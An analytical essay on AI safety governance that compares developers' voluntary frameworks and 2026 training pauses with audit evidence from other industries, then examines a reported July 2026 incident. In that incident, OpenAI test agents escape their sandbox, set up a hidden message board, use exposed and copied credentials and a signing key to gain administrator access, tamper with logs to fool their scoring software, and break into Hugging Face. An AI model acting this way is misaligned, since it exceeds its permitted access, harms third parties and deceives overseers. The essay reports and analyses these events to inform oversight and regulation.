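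Anthropic's revision had more influence, because many people considered its framework the strongest. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. A footnote in an earlier version had already allowed weaker safeguards in response to a rival, and the new policy applied similar reasoning to the pause.

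Critics on the Future of Life Institute's panel called such changes a "moving goalpost". One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that area, partly because the company had promised outside reviews of its risk reports. The panel also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

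Under conditions of this kind, one developer can release the others from their promises. Suppose four developers each promise to pause unless a rival carries on. If one carries on, the other three may do so too, so the promise restrains them only as much as it restrains the least cautious developer. If the promises had been unconditional, the other three would have stopped.

Anthropic's argument is still partly persuasive, because it would do little good for three developers to pause if a fourth went on to cause the disaster. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it could end.

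Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative. Meanwhile, new laws have prompted companies to put more in writing. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to match state laws, and Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

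Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive than the compliance document. This points to a possible side effect of laws like California's, which penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A company can put the promises it is sure to keep in the document regulators enforce, and leave the ambitious ones in another document it can still change.

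### The pauses of 2026

By the end of August 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work, although none of the American state laws required them to. Earlier, the newsletter Transformer had titled its article about Anthropic's revision *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also entered other organisations' systems, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

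In September, after an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (quoted in Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

These pauses are better evidence of voluntary restraint than any published policy, because a company that delays risks falling behind its competitors. Together with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, they show that developers will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage without a legal order. None of the four assessments considers them. Even the most recent, by the Future of Life Institute, used evidence only up to 3 June.

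The pauses mostly came after something had gone wrong, but safety frameworks are supposed to make companies act beforehand. OpenAI came closer to doing so in early August. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" risk level, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had defined that level in its own framework, so the framework seems to have worked roughly as intended.

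OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August without needing any outsider to agree that the new safeguards were ready. The agent got round its internet limits on 20 September, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since the incident may have had nothing to do with that run.

### What companies do but don't publish

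Scores based on public documents can be too high or too low. Suppose one company requires two people to approve every use of its main decryption key but never says so publicly. Another describes the same rule on its website, but its engineers routinely bypass it. The second company would score higher on any of these rubrics that credited the rule. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that outsiders can't tell such cases apart without independent audits.

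Developers can fairly reply that they never promised to publish all this evidence. Wang and colleagues note that only one of the eight White House commitments concerned public reporting. When MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signatories in 2024 how they had carried out their promises, six answered. They described progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but offered less evidence on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions from the companies' public documents, which suggests that the companies' scores reflect more than a failure to publicize their work.

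Companies can also argue that publishing too much would expose them to lawsuits or help attackers. A thief could use a detailed description of who can access a model's weights, for example. Still, at least one company met each of the three White House indicators on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

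## What other industries show about outside inspection

Outsiders can rarely compare what an AI developer reports with what it does. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that made this comparison for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A second team measured pollution soon after the factories' own auditors had reported it. The economists also chose at random which factories would follow new audit rules, so they could test whether changing auditors' incentives makes their reports more honest, and whether honest reports make factories cleaner.

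### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly outside audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. In the ordinary system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could decertify auditors that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

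Plants in the ordinary system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have taken all the required measurements for the lower price.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes over two years. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate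 quarter received 35,000.

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

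Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). For one common type of water pollution reading, at plants whose waste water received no further treatment, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. But nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

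The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that expected a severe penalty.

### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy each contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately and get meaningful results.

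The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker because these bonuses began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped when the bonuses started. This suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution and became more accurate once they were paid for accuracy. However, the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

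The changes also seem to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have helped auditors win work even with back-checks. With a higher fee but no back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and invented the readings. A regulator that copied only one of the four changes should not expect the full 80% reduction.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also measured only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have begun to collude if the scheme had lasted longer.

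### Why more inspections are not always better

The same four economists ran another experiment in Gujarat alongside the audit trial, on visits by the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at some plants increased compliance only slightly.

The extra visits went to plants chosen at random and uncovered fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half the plants less than once a year but might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. A visit chosen by the regulator reduced pollution by an estimated three times as much as a random one. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a random visit to an ordinary plant was unlikely to lead to one of those penalties.

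Random inspections had a larger effect on workplace safety in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The results are compatible with a fall in injury rates as small as 2%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

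Levine told Congress that the random selection made the study comparable to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence "moderate" in a review with the same title. The researchers knew which workplaces the regulator had drawn at random, but not the full list it had drawn them from, so they built a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and size. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the result credible but doesn't rule out every other explanation.

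A later study of federal inspections used a proper lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, and had a much larger sample of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected in that period, and 24% of the others were inspected later, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, and that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

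The workplace studies suggest that the number of incidents developers report could be a misleading measure of whether AI audits work. In his testimony, Levine (2012) explained why the California researchers avoided employers' own injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and make employers fill them, so recorded injuries can rise even if the workplace has become safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The researchers instead counted workers' compensation claims, which inspections gave employers no new reason to record differently. If AI developers reported more incidents after mandatory audits began, the increase might similarly mean that the audits were working.

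### Industry promises without outside checks

The American chemical industry offers a closer parallel to AI companies' voluntary frameworks. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. But in the early years they assessed their own progress, and the association did little to punish those that fell short.

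In a 2000 study, the management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the plants of American chemical companies that had joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary program, with the plants of companies that had not. They used the emissions data that US law required both groups to report, and adjusted for plant size and type of production. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions.

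The study does not prove that Responsible Care made companies dirtier. Companies with bad reputations may have had the most to gain from membership and may also have been the slowest to improve. The companies also reported their own emissions figures. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an industry's collective promise is enough to make its members perform better than other companies.

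In AI, members of the Frontier Model Forum scored well above other companies on the 2023 White House commitments. This does not necessarily contradict King and Lenox, because those scores measured what companies disclosed, while King and Lenox measured a physical result. A chemical company with an excellent published code and rising emissions would have scored well on disclosure and badly on emissions.

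The chemical association later accepted part of the criticism. From the mid-2000s, it required members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems. King and Lenox's data ended in the 1990s, so their findings can't show whether certification helped.

### Voluntary certificates and the companies that seek them

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, built on the same idea as the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor checks that a company has procedures for setting targets, training staff and correcting mistakes. The standard does not limit how much the company may pollute.

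In two 2005 studies of American plants, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that plants with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than those without and spent less time in breach of air-pollution law. They considered the standard a weak form of discipline because an outsider audits the company but the public doesn't see the audit. If such a scheme can improve conduct, ISO/IEC 42001 could too.

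The main objection is that plants chose whether to seek a certificate. A manager who already planned to cut emissions would find certification easier and more attractive, so the plant might have improved just as much without it. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this by controlling for each plant's earlier emissions and legal record, and by modelling the decision to join. These corrections depend on assumptions about what makes plants join, which a random lottery would have made unnecessary.

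Levine shows how misleading selection bias can be, using a government scheme that recognises employers with good safety records. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, some have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms may join the scheme. Every member will then appear to have improved after adopting the method. ISO 14001 is less prone to this error because it doesn't require low emissions for entry, but selection bias remains a problem.

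The first AI developers to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may likewise be those that already had the best procedures. If so, comparing them with uncertified developers would tend to overstate the certificate's effect.

### A certified factory that hid its silicone

Compulsory certification can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone, which was cheaper than the medical-grade gel it had declared. EU law required a notified body to assess the implants before PIP could sell them. PIP used the German assessor TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system and audited it regularly.

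TÜV Rheinland announced its visits to the breast implant maker PIP in advance. Employees used the notice to hide the industrial silicone and related documents, and the auditors saw a factory that appeared to follow its approved procedures. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

The French medical-products regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures and it sent inspectors to the factory. It then took the implants off the market. PIP collapsed, and in 2013 a French court convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

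A German patient later argued that TÜV Rheinland could have detected the deception from delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown what silicone PIP was buying. An auditor could have compared how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold. The same kind of comparison can reveal gaps in an AI agent's log.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records. They had to take the necessary steps only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. An assessor that PIP had successfully deceived would have had little such evidence. The EU's medical-device regulation, adopted the same year, now requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, so a dishonest manufacturer could still go years without one.

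### An aircraft maker that checked its own work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far stronger powers than any AI regulator. No airliner may carry passengers in the United States without its approval. But it has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do many of its technical checks, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise for all of them. Boeing employees did some of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017.

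The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, after an early safety assessment, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false sensor readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

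In 2020, after an 18-month investigation, a US House committee criticised the conflict of interest faced by Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. About four in ten respondents to an internal Boeing survey in 2016 said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, a problem that more independent engineers would not have solved.

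Boeing had also withheld information. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS. The group left the software out of its report, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it.

The FAA eventually used its power to ground the 737 MAX, after China and many other countries had already done so. The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months, which cost Boeing billions of dollars. Congress then tightened the delegation system, for example by requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf.

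These two notorious failures show how an assessor with legal backing can still miss important problems, but they can't show how well certification works on average. Case histories rarely cover the faulty parts that inspectors reject, and commercial flying is very safe despite the two crashes.

### What the successful schemes had in common

The next table compares the cases on three features: who chose the assessor, whether checks came as a surprise, and what a company risked.

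| Case | Who chose the assessor | Surprise checks | What the company risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, ordinary audits** | The plant | No | Fines, closure, loss of utilities | Widespread false reports |
| **Gujarat, reformed audits** | The researchers, at random | Yes, to check the auditor | The same | About 80% fewer false reports; less pollution |
| **California workplaces** | The state sent its own inspectors | Usually | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9.4% fewer injuries |
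| **Responsible Care, early years** | Nobody; members assessed themselves | No | Little | Slower improvement than non-members |
| **ISO 14001** | The plant | Not normally | Loss of the certificate | Better results, but possibly because better plants joined |
| **PIP** | The manufacturer | No | Loss of the certificate and the market | Years of undetected fraud |
| **737 MAX** | The FAA, relying partly on Boeing employees | Not the main method | Refusal of approval, grounding | Two fatal crashes before the FAA acted |

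The two Gujarat rows are the most informative, because both groups of plants faced the same regulator and the same penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had punished about 10% of the plants by disconnecting their utilities. Auditors in the ordinary system still hid violations, so severe penalties did not make them report honestly.

Once the reports became accurate, the plants that cleaned up were those at greatest risk of closure, so sanctions did have an effect. An independent assessor and a serious penalty therefore seem to serve different purposes, and the scheme needed both. In its early years, Responsible Care had no independent assessors or serious penalties.

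The value of surprise inspections is harder to isolate. Even under Gujarat's new rules, auditors arranged their visits in advance, and only the back-checks were unannounced. PIP's fraud suggests that surprise matters most when a company can hide the evidence in a few days.

The Illinois audit law resembles Gujarat's ordinary system more than the reformed one in how auditors are chosen. The developer selects and pays the auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's tests. Illinois has rules to protect auditors' independence, but so did Gujarat's ordinary system. Illinois has the advantage that developers must publish a version of the report, so customers and researchers can question it.

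### Few developers and few assessors

Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, while only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and six signed the White House accord. A regulator could inspect every one of these companies several times a year, so it would not have to guess which to visit, but it would still have to choose which systems and records to examine. The evidence on targeting suggests giving inspectors some freedom to follow their suspicions when they make that choice, and also having them examine a random sample that the company can't predict.

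Random assignment of auditors could work with a small number of companies. Suppose a public body assigns three qualified auditors to six developers by lottery. Each auditor then has a one-in-three chance of drawing any given developer again, whatever it wrote in its last report, so a lenient report wins no extra business. The lottery shouldn't take place every year, though. Duflo and colleagues point out that longer assignments may be better when auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do. This probably applies to AI audits that take several months.

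Back-checks would be harder to staff in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and the engineering colleges that checked their work were never allowed to audit the same class of plant, so the colleges had no reason to win favour with the plants. In AI, the same small group of experts might have to serve as both auditors and back-checkers, and some would hope to work for the developers later.

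Government institutes could fill part of this gap, because they don't sell audits. The UK's AI Security Institute did something like a back-check when its tests of GPT-6 Astra contradicted OpenAI's own. But the institute needs the developer's agreement to get access, whereas the plants in Gujarat could not refuse to admit the engineers.

A concentrated industry also has more power over its regulator. In this respect, AI developers are more like Boeing than a textile factory in Surat. Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers to explain their own designs. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it borrowed a developer's staff to test the developer's models. It could instead pay specialists enough to work for it directly. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is small compared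 with the revenue of the companies they would examine.

Duflo and colleagues note that when a few large auditors dominate a market, each has a valuable reputation to protect, so it may report honestly even if the client pays. They add that recent American history gives little reason to rely on this without a regulator. A few credit-rating agencies dominated their market before the 2008 financial crisis, but they still gave top ratings to securities that later failed.

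### Products that change and safety that nobody can measure

Factory equipment changes slowly enough for a back-check ten days later to measure roughly the same thing. An AI developer may change a model's instructions, tools or filters several times in that time. If the back-checker got a different result, nobody could tell whether the auditor had been careless or the system had changed.

Software is easier to recheck than smoke, however, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the version the auditor tested, including its settings, and the back-checker can test the same copy months later. Suppose an auditor runs 200 tests and invents the results of ten. If a second team repeats a random 40 of the tests, it has about a 90% chance of picking at least one with an invented result. Repeating tests would check the auditor's honesty but not whether customers were still using that version,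 so the regulator would need a separate rule requiring developers to report important changes.

The 737 MAX shows why such a rule should cover small changes that add up. The FAA certified the aircraft as a new version of a design it had first approved in the 1960s, which allowed Boeing to concentrate on the differences. A developer could similarly describe a new model as a modest update of one that an assessor had already examined. The EU's Code of Practice already exempts some models from outside evaluation on similar grounds. An assessor should therefore decide whether an update is minor and compare it with the last fully tested version, not just the previous one.

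The lack of an agreed measure of safety is a more serious obstacle. In Gujarat, the limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an engineer with the right equipment could show that an auditor's reading was wrong. Assessors have no comparable number for judging whether an AI model is safe, so two honest evaluators can reach opposite conclusions by designing different tests. Paying auditors according to how closely they agreed with a second evaluator could do harm, since the two might copy each other's methods and overlook the same dangers.

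The approach fits audit logs, agent permissions and key custody much better, because a second assessor who repeats a test of these controls should get the same result. If the first auditor reported that a control worked and it plainly doesn't, the regulator has grounds to cut that auditor's fee or remove the auditor from the register.

Unannounced visits would help most with the tests of permissions and key use, because a developer can change those controls overnight. A developer that expected a visit on Tuesday could narrow its agents' permissions on Monday and widen them again on Wednesday. It could also tell staff to follow the two-person rule for keys while the assessor was there. Surprise would matter less for logs if an outsider already held their hashes, because the developer could not easily alter an old log undetected.

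Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's power, and the FAA could ground an aircraft, but no American state law gives a regulator an equivalent power over a frontier model that fails an audit. If developers behaved like Gujarat's plants, better audits would make their reports more accurate, but a developer that faced only a small fine might not fix the problem.

A regulator could adapt the Gujarat experiment to AI by randomising within each company. Randomising between companies wouldn't work with only six developers, because chance differences between two groups of three would hide any effect. The regulator might randomly select half of a developer's internal agent systems for surprise permission checks, leave the rest on the ordinary schedule, and compare how many faults a later inspection found in each half. Engineers might apply the lessons to both halves, which would make the checks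 look less effective than they were. Even so, a trial on a few hundred systems would provide better evidence about AI inspection than any factory study can.

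## The Hugging Face intrusion: what each kind of rule did in practice

No regulator has tried Gujarat's reforms on AI developers, but an incident in July 2026 tested several other kinds of rule at once. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments, California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and the EU's AI Act already required developers to report serious incidents. Older laws against public nuisances and misleading business practices also applied.

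### From an impossible task to an intrusion

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the problems began in May, when some agents received tasks that depended on files they couldn't access. One agent tried to escape its environment and failed. Others left notes for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software, and the notes became an unauthorised message board.

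| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent tries to get out; others begin exchanging notes |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the forbidden activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service, and shut it down |
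| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations with new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

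The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the problems in their evaluation, and they were looking for them. They ran their own code on part of the platform's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, also took part. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the evaluation to measure what the models could do without them.

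METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### What the intrusion showed about logs, permissions and keys

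OpenAI had enough records to reconstruct the agents' actions almost day by day after the intrusion and to review millions of earlier training and evaluation runs, but nobody had acted decisively on the warnings in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

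Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the company. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had recovered Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

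An auditor looking for gaps in a log would make the same kind of comparison. The comparison worked because Hugging Face kept records that OpenAI and its agents did not control. Evidence from the agents' own environment was less reliable. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the software that scored their work.

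The agents also lacked Hugging Face's consent to enter its systems. OpenAI could let them attack its own test systems, but not Hugging Face's systems. The agents got in with 14 users' credentials that they found in a public dataset, but finding working credentials didn't give them the right to use them. A credential that worked only for one named agent, like Ana's permission, would have been much less useful to anyone else who found it.

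Agents had already used exposed credentials on Hugging Face without permission on 26 May, six weeks before the July intrusion. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two events were connected.

OpenAI distinguishes the users' credentials, which were already exposed on the internet, from others that the agents extracted from Hugging Face's production systems, though some accounts describe all of them as stolen. Hugging Face could do little to stop its users from publishing their own credentials, although platforms can search for exposed credentials and cancel them.

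OpenAI also failed to protect a signing key. Agents copied it from the internal service and used it to give themselves administrator access. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and regained that access. The key still worked because nobody had replaced it, as with Microsoft's old signing key. A hardware security module should have prevented the copying, but not necessarily the misuse.

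### What OpenAI did voluntarily

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, one day after making the connection. It brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

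This was a much fuller response than the Seoul commitments required, but OpenAI chose the investigators and what they would investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, in the web version of their report. Both periods leave out May, when the agents began exchanging notes and first reached the internet, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of those weeks.

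Six days was also a short time for that much material. Reading 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days, and three people on site for six days would have had 18 between them. They would have needed software or samples, which is reasonable, but they had little time to follow up on anything unexpected.

OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its test environments, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training, and a central process for handling incidents. It had not used the automatic reviewer from its commercial products in these internal tests. When it later ran the reviewer on records of the intrusion, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

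OpenAI's disclosure counts in favour of voluntary commitments, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so staying silent would have been risky. The case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have been as open about an intrusion that no victim had noticed.

Other developers have had similar incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

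### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The law's wording makes this conclusion understandable. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused no known injuries and nowhere near $1 billion in damage.

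The remaining part of the definition is more open to argument. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour are exempt. The incident may be covered, because the agents tried to tamper with logs and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. However, much of the agents' activity was breaking in rather than deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could dispute whether it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state's reading is defensible, but it means that an attack on another company by hundreds of agents acting without human direction can fall below the threshold.

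Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed an earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. The intrusion would have had a better chance of qualifying as a reportable incident under that bill, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much it increased the risk. The bill would also have required annual outside audits from 2026.

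Gizmodo reported in August that OpenAI had also called on California to tighten SB 53. OpenAI may not welcome every stricter rule, but its request weakens the argument that the present threshold is the most that developers can tolerate.

The threshold applies only to incident reports. SB 53 separately requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which must address catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. If OpenAI broke its framework while running the July evaluations, it could have violated the law even without a reportable incident.

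OpenAI had already faced an accusation of this kind in February 2026, when the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that the company had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported that the case could become the first test of the law and expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI disputed the claim, saying it was confident it had complied. The watchdog could publicise its reading of the framework, but only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53.

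### Why the EU rule reached further

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that EU law required developers to report an incident like this one, but they warn that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the events.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An intrusion can therefore qualify even if nobody is hurt, though people could still dispute how much damage to a company's computers amounts to serious harm to property.

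A future incident could fall outside the Act because of its exemption for research. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI already offered GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, to customers. If only the research prototype had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply. The duty to report the attack might therefore have depended on Sol's involvement, even though Sol did less of the damage than the prototype.

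A regulator could reply that the exemption protects experiments, not attacks on outside systems. The Act already excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. But OpenAI had not meant to test anything in the real world, so a court would have to decide whether an accidental escape counts as such testing.

The Commission also could not yet enforce the rules for these models when Hugging Face was attacked. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack ended. The Commission can now use these powers to supervise OpenAI, though OpenAI might challenge a fine for something it did in July.

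### California's suit under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Neither of the suit's two claims is directly under SB 53.

SB 53 could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to enforce other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53.

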